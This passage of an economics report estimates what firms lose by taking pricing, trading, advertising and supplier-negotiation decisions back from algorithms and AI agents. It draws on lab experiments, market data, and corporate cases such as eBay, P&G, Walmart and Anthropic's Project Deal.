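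Sellers can buy "repricers", programs that change prices according to rules such as staying ten cents below the cheapest rival. Brown and MacKay's 2025 paper describes one vendor whose basic version updates prices hourly and whose premium version reacts to rivals within 90 seconds. Suppose a seller who sets prices by hand has a rival who uses the premium version, and she undercuts that rival three times a day. She would hold the Buy Box for less than five minutes a day, unless she went below the rival's programmed minimum.

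Brown and MacKay note that Chen and colleagues and, more recently, Musolff found Amazon sellers using automated pricing rules to undercut a competitor by a fixed amount. Musolff also found rules that undercut a rival and then return to a higher price. A person setting prices by hand could make sales while such a rival's price was high, but only until the program began undercutting her again. These findings describe how sellers set prices, so an assessor would still need the earnings of similar sellers with and without a repricer to calculate a withdrawal cost.

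Simple pricing rules can also do worse than a clerk who checks prices once a week. In 2011 one bookseller on Amazon set its price for a book about flies at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival set its own at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%, until the book was listed at nearly $24 million.

### An experiment in which people could refuse the algorithm

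Laboratory experiments can measure all three profit figures in the identity. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, the experiment where people undercut an algorithm at their own expense, 300 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam played sellers who competed in pairs. A third always set their own prices, a third could hand pricing over to an algorithm for a whole game, and a third could ask the algorithm for recommendations and override them.

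In each round, both sellers chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers, each willing to pay up to 4, bought from the cheaper seller or split evenly if the prices were the same. The sellers had no costs. Everyone played five games, each with a 95% chance of continuing after every round.

The experimenters had trained the algorithm against other algorithms, and it had learned to keep prices high. It charged 4 whenever both sellers had charged 4 in the previous round. If the other seller undercut it, it charged 1 until both sellers had charged 1 in the same round, and then went back to 4. Participants practised against it before the games began and saw how much earlier users had earned.

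A seller who charged 4 alongside the algorithm earned 120 a round, or 240 over two rounds. One who charged 3 took all the customers and earned 180, but then had to charge 1 and earn 30 before the algorithm would return to 4, for a two-round total of 210. The algorithm's user lost much more, earning nothing in the first round and 30 in the second.

In 44 of the 127 markets that matched a person with a fully delegated algorithm, the person repeated this cycle. Only about 27% of people matched with such an algorithm cooperated throughout. Users who faced the cycle earned an average of 21 a round, while other users matched with a person earned 90. The experimenters suggest that some participants cared more about beating the other seller than about their own earnings.

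Between 45% and 86% of participants used the algorithm, depending on the game and on whether they could override it. Use was higher among those who could override it, but it fell in both groups. The algorithm was designed to keep prices high, but it ended up lowering them. By the last game, the average market price was about 3.1 among people without access to it, 2.7 among those who could delegate fully and 2.2 among those who could get recommendations.

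Prices fell furthest with recommendations because participants followed them selectively. Many charged less than 4 when the algorithm recommended 4, which triggered the algorithm's punishment. When it recommended 1, between 32% and 43% charged more, which delayed the return to high prices.

The table applies the identity to each seller's average profit per round.

| Role of the algorithm | Both use it | One prices by hand against it | Both price by hand | Withdrawal cost | Forgone benefit | Competitive penalty |
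|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the price | 120.0 | 95.2 | 50.3 | 24.8 | 69.7 | −44.9 |
| Recommends a price | 68.7 | 61.5 | 70.0 | 7.2 | −1.3 | 8.5 |

A seller who withdrew from full delegation alone would lose 21% of her profit, while her rival's profit would fall by more than half, from 120 to 57. The competitive penalty is negative because the rival's algorithm keeps returning to a high price, which she can match or undercut. When the algorithm only recommends prices, the penalty is positive, and both sellers would earn slightly more if they gave up the algorithm together. That would make it a mild arms race, but few pairs rejected the recommendations, so the difference may be due to chance.

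The table probably exaggerates what sellers would lose by withdrawing from full delegation together. The pairs who earned 50 by hand had both refused the algorithm, and people who refuse it may compete harder than most. Some also started by checking whether the other seller was using it, which made cooperation harder. Where nobody had access to the algorithm, prices averaged about 2.8, which gives each seller roughly 83 a round. Using 83 for *MM* reduces the forgone benefit from 70 to about 37. Firms could therefore lose much less under a rule that removed the algorithm from the whole market than when two sellers each choose to refuse it.

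Real pricing managers may behave differently from participants who earned about €19 each. A manager who gave up profit every week just to hurt a rival would have to explain it to her employer.

### When everyone has to use a rule

In the experiment that Hillenbrand and colleagues published in September 2026, participants built their own pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial repricers and couldn't set prices by hand. They chose a starting price from 2 to 10, one rule for when they held the Buy Box and another for when they had lost it. A rule could match the rival's price, for example, or undercut it by 1. Each participant's rules then competed against a rival's for 50 periods, with the two sides taking turns to change prices. Participants couldn't alter their rules until the next game.

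The researchers varied the help the dashboard offered. Some participants saw a warning about price wars, some could ask an AI chatbot for advice, and some could choose from ready-made rules. Most of these features raised prices, mainly because participants set higher starting prices and picked less aggressive rules. Prices were highest when the dashboard supplied a tit-for-tat rule, which cooperates as long as the rival does. The chatbot's advice did not raise them further. When the researchers had AI models build the rules instead, models designed to reason through problems reached substantially higher prices than people did, while simpler models reached low prices.

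The opportunity to undercut by hand may explain why access to an algorithm lowered prices in the 2025 experiment, while most of the added features raised prices in the 2026 experiment. But the two markets also differed in how sellers took turns and in who designed the rules. The 2026 experiment had no group that priced by hand, so it cannot measure a withdrawal cost, but its results suggest that vendors can influence one. If a warning about price wars raises the profits of firms that delegate pricing, each of those firms has more to lose by stopping.

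How much a firm loses by pricing by hand also depends on the rules its rivals choose. If a rival's program matched the kettle shop's prices, the shop would keep most of its customers while its owner decided what to charge. If the program undercut every price by a penny, she could lose comparison shoppers whenever she stopped checking the rival's prices. She could find out which kind of program she faced by changing a few kettle prices and seeing what her rival charged the next day.

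## Measuring the cost of withdrawal in financial trading

On a stock exchange, a rival's computer can exploit an out-of-date price within millionths of a second, whereas the kettle shop's customers might take all morning to notice one. A firm that quotes prices all day could hardly compete with such rivals by hand. An investor who holds shares for years needs speed much less, so the cost of withdrawal in finance depends heavily on the kind of trading.

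### Why an outdated quote loses money

A market maker offers to buy and sell the same share throughout the day and earns the gap between the two prices, called the spread. Suppose a market maker bids £9.99 for a company's shares and offers them at £10.01. While the shares are worth £10, it makes a penny on each one it trades. Then good news raises their value to £10.06. Until the market maker raises its prices, anyone can buy at £10.01 and gain 5p a share. If a faster trader buys 1,000 shares, the market maker loses £50, and it must trade 5,000 shares with ordinary customers to earn that back.

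Traders call this sniping. The news is often a price change that everyone can see, so the sniper doesn't need secret information. For example, when the price of contracts on the S&P 500 index of US shares jumps in Chicago, funds that track the index are immediately worth more wherever they trade.

Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in 2015 that sniping leads to an arms race. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) summarises the argument. Exchanges process messages one at a time in order of arrival. Even if ten firms see the same news at the same moment and have identical equipment, one message arrives first and its sender takes the profit. Each firm therefore has a reason to pay for a little more speed. Firms have bought microwave links between cities, built trading rules into computer hardware and rented space on the roofs of exchanges.

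Suppose, using invented figures, that five fast firms trade a share whose price jumps once an hour, with £50 at stake each time. At each jump, one firm, the market maker, tries to cancel its old quote while the other four, the snipers, try to trade against it. Each firm has a one in five chance of being first, so a sniper earns £10 an hour on average and the market maker loses £40. No firm would make the market unless it paid as well as sniping, so the spread has to bring in £50 an hour from customers, which leaves the market maker with £10 too. A slow firm that quoted the same prices would also earn £50 an hour from customers, but it would lose the same amount to snipers because it would lose every race, so it would only break even.

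If fast equipment costs £8 an hour, each firm makes £2 when all five have it (*DD*). A firm that gives it up alone makes nothing (*MD*). If all five gave it up, they would be equally slow, so each would still win a fifth of the races and keep the full £10 (*MM*). The withdrawal cost is £2, the sum of a forgone benefit of minus £8 and a competitive penalty of £10. As in the kettle shops' arms race, the firms would gain only by stopping together.

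Giving up the fastest equipment is a much smaller step than having people set quotes again. Investors might gain if firms stopped racing to be fastest, but they would probably pay more to trade if every market maker went back to quoting by hand. Aquilina and colleagues note that trading costs fell as computers replaced people, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s.

### Counting the races in London

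Sniping was hard to measure because ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, so researchers could see the winner of a race but not the losers. Aquilina and colleagues used a UK financial services law to obtain the full message traffic between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange. Their data covered the shares of the 350 largest listed companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the total as 2.2 billion messages. A cancellation that arrived too late, or an order to buy at a price that was no longer available, shows that a firm raced and lost.

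The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to something on a screen, at least 20,000 times as long. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after a loser's, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order.

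Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in the FTSE 100, or 44% if the count includes races lasting up to three thousandths of a second. The average race was worth about £2, and in roughly a fifth of races the winning trade was at a loss one second later. At 537 races a day per share, the total was about £1,100 a day for each share, or £27 million a year for the whole index. Six firms won 82% of the races. If all races were worth the same, those firms would have made about £22 million a year between them, an average of just under £4 million each, before equipment costs. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races in stock markets worldwide are worth around $5 billion a year.

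These figures measure the prize for speed, but a firm's cost of withdrawing could be higher or lower. A fast firm that slowed down would lose most of its winnings and have its quotes sniped more often by rivals, but it would save the cost of its equipment. Aquilina and colleagues cite research by Baron and co-authors, who found in Swedish data that faster high-frequency firms earned significantly more than slower ones. Faster firms may also have better staff and forecasts, so speed alone might not explain the gap.

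Participants outside the top six kept posting quotes even though they often lost. They supplied about 58% of the shares that changed hands in races and took only about 20%. In the model, a slow firm can survive this way because the spread just covers its losses. But some were probably investors who had left fixed-price orders unattended, so the 58% figure isn't proof that a slow market maker can stay in business. A person quoting by hand would also be far slower than the slow computers in the data.

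### The specialists of the New York Stock Exchange

On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), specialists used to make the market in the shares assigned to them. In early 2003 the exchange began replacing the quotes they entered by hand with automatic ones. The exchange now calls specialists designated market makers, and they work partly by hand and partly by computer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020). By early 2020 about 80% of the exchange's volume was electronic. The number of floor brokers, who trade on behalf of clients, had fallen from about 2,000 a few decades earlier to a few hundred.

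Electronic trading firms took over much of the specialists' work. Goldman Sachs sold its market-making business on the floor to one such firm, IMC, in 2014, and Barclays sold its business to another, GTS, in 2016. This fits the selection version of the argument from competition, but the exchange had also taken away some of the specialists' privileges, including an early look at incoming orders, so speed was probably not their only problem. These businesses also didn't automate and then go back to quoting by hand, so their exit, like the failure of People Express, is better evidence of the harm of falling behind than of the cost of withdrawal.

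### When Wall Street firms gave up program trading

In the late 1980s several large Wall Street firms stopped a profitable kind of computer-assisted trading, at least for a while. The NYSE defined a program trade as one involving at least 15 stocks with a total value above $1 million. About half of program trading was index arbitrage, which exploits gaps between the price of a stock index and the price of its futures contracts.

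*The Operation of Futures Markets*, a chapter in a 1990 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives an example. On 27 January 1989 the S&P 500 closed at 293.82, while a contract that would settle at the index's value in March closed at 296.30. A trader who bought the shares and sold the contract could lock in the difference of 2.48 points, whatever the index did before March. At $500 a point, this was worth $1,240 a contract before trading costs and interest. The gap could close before the trader had finished buying, so it helped to have a computer send all the share orders at once.

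Many people blamed program trading for the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 508 points. Shearson Lehman and E. F. Hutton, which were merging, suspended it for their own accounts in January 1988, saying clients and their own brokers were worried about volatility. Salomon Brothers said it would continue and that its clients were not pressing it to stop, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial Practice Halted by 2 Brokerages*. In May, Salomon suspended it too, along with Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns, Kidder Peabody and Paine Webber. The Los Angeles Times' *5 Brokerages Suspend Own Program Trades* reported that all five called their suspensions temporary. Only Bear Stearns also stopped program trading for clients.

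The five defended index arbitrage as good for the market, and none said that the critics were right. They implied that they were stopping because of public criticism and the threat of regulation. By October 1989 some had resumed index arbitrage.

| Firm | First stopped for its own account | Position at the end of October 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch | By January 1988 | Still out, and now stopping for clients too |
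| Goldman Sachs | After the 1987 crash | Still out, but trading for clients |
| Paine Webber | May 1988 | Still out, and now stopping for clients too |
| Morgan Stanley | May 1988 | Had resumed, now stopping again |
| Bear Stearns | May 1988 | Had resumed, now stopping again |
| Kidder Peabody | May 1988 | Had resumed, now stopping again |

The second round of suspensions followed a 190-point fall in the Dow on 13 October 1989. Kemper Financial Services, a large money manager in Chicago, told Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns, Kidder and Oppenheimer that it would stop using them as brokers because they did program trading for their own accounts. Within days Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Oppenheimer had given in, and Kemper said it would return to them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Major Brokerages to Curb Program Trading Activity*. The president of Bear Stearns said that "a lot of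 major clients" objected. Kidder stopped the following Monday. It had been the third most active index arbitrage firm in September, trading 34.6 million shares, while Morgan Stanley ranked first with 53.1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrill Lynch, Kidder Peabody Curb Program Trades* (1989).

### What the suspensions cost

In 1988 Salomon said that index arbitrage for its own account brought in less than 0.2% of its revenue, and Morgan Stanley put its share at about 0.5% for the first quarter. However, Perrin Long, a brokerage industry analyst, estimated that stopping could cut the larger firms' pre-tax profits by as much as 10 to 20%, partly because their other business was doing badly. These firms could have survived even a 20% cut.

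Rivals that continued probably gained. In January 1988, after program trading had declined, the gaps between futures and share prices widened, which increased the potential profit for anyone still trading on them. The wider gaps gave firms that had stopped a stronger reason to return, but didn't necessarily add to their losses. A firm that gave up index arbitrage lost its arbitrage profits whether or not its rivals continued, so nearly all of its withdrawal cost was forgone benefit, and the competitive penalty was close to zero.

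The boycott shows that *DD* can fall because customers dislike the delegation. Suppose a broker makes $20 million a year from index arbitrage and $30 million from clients who will leave unless it stops. Stopping leaves it $10 million a year better off than continuing, but an assessor who counted only the trading profits would conclude that withdrawal cost $20 million. The threat of losing clients was real even before Kemper acted. Robert Kirby, a money manager who served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1987 crash, had already cut his firm's business with four brokerages by 20 to 25% over program trading.

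Program trading later grew well beyond its level in the 1980s. It accounted for 43.6% of NYSE volume in one week of December 2002, according to Mondo Visione's *Program Trading Averaged 43.6 Percent of NYSE Volume* (2002), compared with 13.8% in September 1989. By then Morgan Stanley was doing most of its program trading for its own account. Index arbitrage, however, fell from about 7% of all trading on the exchange to about 5% over the same period. It made up 49.9% of program trading in September 1989, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Program Trading Draws Fire*, but only 11.2% in that week of 2002.

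These suspensions are also an imperfect test because the firms stopped an activity instead of handing it from software to people. Furbush, a former economist at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who thought critics had exaggerated the harm from program trading, wrote in *Program Trading in Context* (1991) that on every trading floor he had seen, people made the decisions and computers mostly routed the orders. If he was right, Morgan Stanley gave up a business that its staff already controlled. According to *The Operation of Futures Markets*, some institutional investors threatened to carry on program trading by hand if the exchange restricted the use of computers, which would have been closer to withdrawal.

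### When the exchange closed its floor

The NYSE closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19 and began reopening it on 26 May with far fewer traders. Designated market makers worked remotely during the closure, but floor brokers could not trade. The closure tested the reverse of withdrawal, since it removed some people from a market that was already mostly electronic.

Share prices were swinging sharply that March, so comparing the weeks before and after the floor closure would have mixed its effects with the pandemic's. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared changes in NYSE stocks with changes in similar stocks on Nasdaq, which has no trading floor. For example, if pricing errors had risen by 30% on Nasdaq and 34% on the NYSE, this method would have attributed the extra four percentage points to the closure.

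The University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) reports that closing the exchange's trading floor widened spreads and increased pricing errors by 2 to 6%. The exchange partially reopened the floor in two stages with different features, which allowed the researchers to look for the cause. They concluded that people who meet face to face pass on useful information that algorithms lack. Roesch added that clients get better results when they give a broker some freedom in how to carry out an order.

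Other evidence on the closure is mixed. The exchange's own researchers also found wider spreads, but the exchange had an interest in showing that its floor was useful. Hu and Murphy studied the auction that sets each share's closing price, where floor brokers play a large part. According to the Congressional Research Service, they found that after the floor closed, the prices the exchange published just before the auction became more accurate and a larger proportion of orders were matched. Both studies could be right, because closing auctions can improve while trading throughout the day gets worse.

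Floor brokers could therefore improve prices even though they could not compete on speed. They helped with large or unusual orders, for which a few minutes of conversation may help more than a fast response. Similarly, while Cboe's options trading floor in Chicago was closed, some customers could not get their most complicated orders completed electronically, according to *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* (McCrank, 2020). Cboe planned to reopen the floor, but it was also developing software to do the same work.

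Better prices don't necessarily mean more profit for the firm that employs the people. If the average spread widens from 2p to 2.1p and trading volume stays the same, investors pay more and market makers earn more. The NYSE estimated that its floor traders saved investors millions of dollars a day, but the exchange doesn't receive those savings. It could lose business if investors noticed the difference and traded elsewhere, but an analysis by a securities industry association found no significant drop in the exchange's market share in the first weeks.

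McCrank also reported that exchange operators' profits beat forecasts in the first quarter of 2020. This is weak evidence that they could do without people, because trading volumes were at record levels and the quarter ended only eight days after the NYSE closed its floor. Market share is a better measure, though five or six weeks may be too short for investors to change where they trade.

### Slow investing

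Slow trading costs very little for an investor who holds shares for years. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that latency races cost other traders about 0.53 basis points (0.0053%) of the value they trade. Suppose a £500 million pension fund sells £100 million of shares and buys another £100 million in a year. The races would cost it about £10,600, or 0.002% of its assets. If the fund's managers chose shares slightly better than software would, adding 0.1 percentage points to its annual return, the fund would gain £500,000, far more than it lost to faster traders.

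Judgement is much harder to measure than speed. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former head of the quantitative investment firm Renaissance Technologies, who said his firm was "right 50.75 percent of the time" and that this was enough to make billions. If trades were independent and of equal size, it would take about 18,000 trades to distinguish that success rate from coin-tossing with reasonable confidence. A trading program might make that many in a day, but a manager who made 100 investment decisions a year would need about 180 years.

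The fund's trustees therefore could not learn from a few years of results whether taking decisions back from software had cost them anything. They might keep the software because they believed it was better, or because they feared that clients would think so. They would also need to check whether it beat a fund that holds every share in an index. In 1991 Furbush cited growing evidence that stock-picking did not outperform the market. If the software can't outperform it either, the fund would lose little by giving it up.

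The trustees could also return only some decisions to people. A committee could choose the shares and decide how long to hold them, while a broker's program split each order into small pieces and placed them over the day. People would then need to act quickly only to stop the program if it malfunctioned.

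## Measuring the cost of withdrawal in purchasing

A firm that pays too much for supplies usually loses only the overpayment, at least at first. The kettle shop loses comparison shoppers the same day if it charges £1 too much for a kettle, but its rivals may never find out if it pays its supplier £1 too much. They gain only if its higher costs later push up its prices, or if they use their own lower costs to undercut it.

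The earlier example of two shops that set prices once a week shows how this changes the withdrawal cost. Each shop pays £20 for a kettle, charges £30 and earns £1,000 a week. Suppose software buys the kettles for both shops, and human buyers would pay £21 per kettle. If one shop returns to human buyers, its profit falls to £900 while prices stay the same. It would also earn £900 if its rival did the same, so the whole £100 is forgone benefit.

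The shop with human buyers then raises its price to £30.67, and its rival follows to £30.33. The first shop now sells about 97 kettles and earns £934, so the withdrawal cost has fallen to £66. All of this is now competitive penalty, because if both shops had withdrawn, they would each charge £31, sell as many kettles as before and earn £1,000 again. An assessor therefore needs to know how quickly changes in purchasing costs affect selling prices, which could take months if suppliers' contracts run for a year.

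### How software buys advertising space

Advertising is an exception, because competitors bid directly against one another for the same space. When someone searches the web or opens a page, the advertising platform runs an auction before the page finishes loading. Nobody can bid by hand that quickly, so even a "manual" bidder only sets a limit in advance, as an airline's analysts do.

Automated bidding sets a separate bid for each auction. The software estimates the chance that a click will lead to a sale and multiplies it by the profit on the sale. If the kettle shop makes £10 on a kettle and one click in fifty leads to a sale, a click is worth 20p on average. But a click from someone who has just read three kettle reviews is worth more than one from a student researching kettles for an essay.

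Suppose, with invented figures, that half the clicks are worth 30p and the other half 10p. The owner can't tell them apart, so she bids up to 20p for all of them, as do her rivals. If clicks cost 15p each, 1,000 clicks earn her £50 after paying for the advertising. Her rivals then buy software that can tell the difference. They push the price of the good clicks up to 25p and let the price of the poor ones fall to 8p. With her 20p limit, she now wins only the 500 poor clicks, which earn her £10. With the same software, she would also win 500 good clicks and earn £35 in total.

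If she alone then gave up the software, she would lose £25: a forgone benefit of minus £15 plus a competitive penalty of £40. This is an arms race, and she would incur the penalty as soon as she changed her bids. The result depends on how well the software predicts sales and whether the platform still allows manual bidding.

### eBay's experiments with switching off search advertisements

The best experiments on automated ad buying tested what happens when a firm stops buying ads. In 2012, eBay was using its own programs to bid on more than 100 million search phrases. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes what happened when eBay switched some of its ads off.

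The first test covered searches that included the word "eBay". eBay stopped buying advertisements for these searches on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine but kept buying them on Google, which provided a comparison. About 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free search results just below, because people who had typed "eBay" were going there anyway.

The second experiment covered search phrases that did not include eBay's name, such as types of product. eBay stopped buying these advertisements on Google in about 30% of US regions for roughly two months. Sales were about 0.7% higher in the regions that kept the advertisements, too small a difference to distinguish from zero. Blake and his co-authors estimated that each dollar spent brought back about 37 cents, so eBay would gain about 63 cents for each dollar it cut. The estimate is imprecise, but nearly all of the plausible range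 lies below break-even. Ordinary statistical methods, which compare spending with sales without an experiment, had produced an estimated return of more than 1,600%.

Those methods went wrong because people who click on an advertisement are often about to buy already. The advertisements did persuade new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on clicks from regular customers. A manager who relied on the ordinary figures would have thought that stopping the advertisements would be ruinous, and could have kept paying for them to avoid a loss that didn't exist.

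eBay compared buying advertisements through software with buying none, so none of this tested human bidders. The results still put an upper limit on the cost of withdrawal. People who took over the bidding could always buy nothing, so apart from their wages they need never lose more than eBay lost by switching the advertisements off. For searches that included eBay's name, that limit was close to zero, even though other advertisers carried on as before.

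The ceiling is much less useful for a firm that depends on advertising. Few people search for the kettle shop by name, and if half its customers arrived through advertisements, it could lose half its sales by switching the advertisements off. Human bidders might keep nearly all of those sales or very few. To find out, the owner would have to let people set the bids in some regions and leave the software running in others, with the same budget in each.

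### The cuts at JPMorgan Chase and Procter & Gamble

In March 2017 the bank JPMorgan Chase took back one decision, the choice of websites, from its advertising software. Its advertisements had been appearing on about 400,000 sites a month, and it cut the list to 5,000. AdExchanger's *JPMorgan Chase Takes Brand Safety Into Its Own Hands* (2017) reported that staff checked each of the 5,000 by hand. The bank acted partly because other companies' advertisements had appeared beside offensive material.

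Kristin Lemkau, the bank's marketing chief, said the bank had seen no decline in its performance measures, but that it had "only been a few days". Marketing Dive quotes her as seeing little change in the cost of showing an ad or in the ad's visibility. Neither measure shows whether the bank opened fewer accounts.

Six months later, Chase was advertising on about 10,000 sites, according to Digiday's *JPMorgan Chase has doubled the number of sites it advertises on*. That was twice as many as after the cut but still only 2.5% of the original number, so the cut presumably hadn't hurt much. An executive at an ad-buying platform told Digiday that the most popular sites, which were probably on the short list already, have far more traffic than the rest.

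Many of the discarded sites may also have been nearly worthless. A later study for the US Association of National Advertisers, summarised by the law firm Katten, found that the average automated campaign ran on more than 40,000 websites. About 35% of spending went on fraud, advertisements nobody could see, sites built only to carry advertising, and similar losses. The study covered only 21 volunteer advertisers, so the averages could differ for others.

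Procter & Gamble (P&G), which makes household goods and was the world's biggest advertiser, made a larger change. AdExchanger (2017) reported that P&G cut more than $100 million of digital advertising in 2017 and reduced its list of sites from thousands to hundreds, with no discernible harm to sales. P&G's finance chief, John Moeller, said that the company's growth rate had not fallen and that the spending it cut had been "largely ineffective", according to DMA's *P&G Throws Down The Digital Ad Spend Gauntlet* (2017). Cavale reported for Reuters that the cuts had reached $200 million by the end of the year.

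Marc Pritchard, P&G's chief brand officer, described the problem partly as advertisers "relinquishing too much control" (quoted in Smith, 2018, *Is P&G down on digital advertising or just plain rational?*). P&G also planned to bring more of its media work in-house, according to Communicate's *P&G sees better attitude among big digital players*.

According to Marketing Edge (2018), P&G cut its payments to several large platforms by 20 to 50% but moved the money into television, audio and e-commerce, which raised the number of people it reached by 10%. Steady sales might therefore mean that the old advertisements did nothing, or that the new ones made up for their loss. P&G was also pressing the platforms to let outsiders audit their figures, so it had a reason to call their advertising ineffective. And $200 million was a small part of its budget, which makes any effect on total sales hard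 to see.

In both companies, people decided where advertisements could appear, while software could still bid for the remaining space. The companies' experience suggests that a large advertiser can take back the choice of sites at little cost, but it provides no estimate of what human bidders would have lost in the auctions.

### Software that negotiates with suppliers

Negotiation is slower than an auction, and people did it well enough before software existed, but a large company has too many suppliers for its buyers to negotiate with them all. Walmart has more than 100,000, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues explain in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that hiring more buyers to deal with these suppliers would have cost more than it gained.

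Walmart tried a chatbot from Pactum that negotiates prices and payment terms with suppliers' staff by message. In a pilot with 100 small suppliers, the chatbot reached agreement with 64%, against a target of 20%. The negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and got longer payment terms, averaging 35 days, according to Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023).

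Suppose a retailer spends £10 million a year with 200 such suppliers. If software reached agreement on 64% of that spending and saved 1.5% on the agreed portion, the retailer would gain £96,000 a year before paying for the software. The retailer would lose that gain if it went back to standard terms. Two human buyers might recover some of the money, but their wages would use up most of it.

Rivals would hardly benefit. If these suppliers provide 5% of everything the retailer buys, £96,000 is about 0.05% of its purchasing costs, or a penny on a £20 kettle. A competitor that kept the software and passed on the whole saving could not undercut the retailer by enough for shoppers to notice, so nearly all of the withdrawal cost would be forgone benefit.

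Pactum has published larger figures. Its co-founder told Fortune in 2021 that a customer like Walmart gained 2.8 to 6.8% in profitability from each deal. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* later reported Pactum's figure for Walmart's average saving, which was 3% from negotiations with 2,000 suppliers at once. Pactum now says that more than 50 large companies run $55 billion of spending through its software. It says one of them, Honeywell, has completed over 2,500 negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%.

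All of these numbers come from the vendor. The pilot's 1.5% is lower, but it isn't independent either, because some of the people who reported it worked for Walmart. None of the figures shows what human buyers would have achieved with the same suppliers, or whether suppliers recovered their discounts when the contracts came up for renewal.

### What a weaker agent loses

Independent researchers have measured what happens when one side has a worse negotiator, but usually both negotiators are AI models. This limits how well the results apply to a firm considering withdrawal, whose human buyers would negotiate with suppliers' AI agents and compete with rivals' agents for the same goods.

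The experiment closest to real trade is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). The company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week, with nobody approving the deals. In the version whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including the purchase of a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the 161 items that sold at least twice across the runs, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a buyer about 12% of the average price.

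A 12% gap would add £2.40 to the cost of a £20 kettle and take away almost a quarter of the kettle shop's £10 margin. The gap would probably be smaller for kettles, because wholesalers publish price lists and sell the same model to many shops, whereas a colleague's broken bicycle has no standard price.

People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. They rated their deals as fair as other people rated theirs, and of 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. An assessor therefore has to measure the cost of a poor negotiator by comparing prices for the same goods, not by asking staff whether they are satisfied.

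Other experiments found smaller gaps, or that something else mattered more. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over the quantity and price of a supply contract, using nine models from three companies. Against a seller using GPT-5.2, the buyer's share of the joint gain fell from 37.9% to 35.2% when it used GPT-5-mini instead of the stronger GPT-5.2. On a contract worth £10,000 to the two sides together, the buyer with the weaker model would get £270 less.

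The choice of vendor could matter more than that. When the strongest models from different companies bargained with each other, swapping buyer and seller changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Alibaba's highly capable Qwen model kept only 27% of the gain as a seller. The largest effect came from how patient each agent was told to be, which both sides knew. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no measurable effect. This may be because patience changed how much an agent lost by delaying in Liang and Xu's game, while telling an agent to negotiate hard changed little except the tone of the messages.

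Weaker agents can also make mistakes. The least capable models in Liang and Xu's study accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable never did. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which tested agents haggling over consumer goods, some buying agents went over budget. Weaker selling agents in that study lost up to 14% of their profit, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025). A shop with a weak agent might save money by going back to a clerk.

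*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) compares AI agents with a human buyer who makes the least possible effort and accepts the supplier's first quote. Its 18 models ran a simulated online shop for a year, bargained with suppliers, and were scored on how much of the bargaining range they kept. Accepting the first quote scored 0.50, while the models scored between 0.60 and 0.81. If the range on a kettle were £4 wide, the best model would pay £1.24 less than the first quote and the worst about 38p less. A clerk who bargained at all would presumably achieve some of that saving.

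### How people compare with agents

Experiments that include people give less reason to expect a penalty for withdrawal. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people and AI models produced similar total gains from trade, although the models accepted most offers and people made concessions out of fairness. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that people tended to settle near the middle of the bargaining range, while several small models settled at its edge. Those models are now old, and newer ones might do better against a person.

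In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip was worth a different amount to each player. In one game, players could hand their turn to an AI model. In another, the model recommended an offer, and in a third it commented on the player's own offer. Groups gained significantly more only when players could delegate their turn. With the other two kinds of help, players often changed or ignored the model's suggestions and went back to trading much as people do without it.

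Players who traded by hand while others delegated gained 21.6%, because the AI's offers were better for everyone, so their competitive penalty in the identity was negative. But these players were one another's trading partners, whereas the kettle shop trades with its suppliers and competes with other shops. If a supplier has only 400 kettles left, a rival's agent could buy them all before the shop's clerk replies to an email.

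The experiment also suggests that a firm could lose much of the benefit of AI without withdrawing it completely. If staff had to approve every offer and changed many of them, the results might fall towards what people would achieve alone. That loss could be acceptable for a large contract. Tomašev and colleagues point out that monitoring an AI agent closely enough for a high-stakes task can cost more than giving the task to a person.

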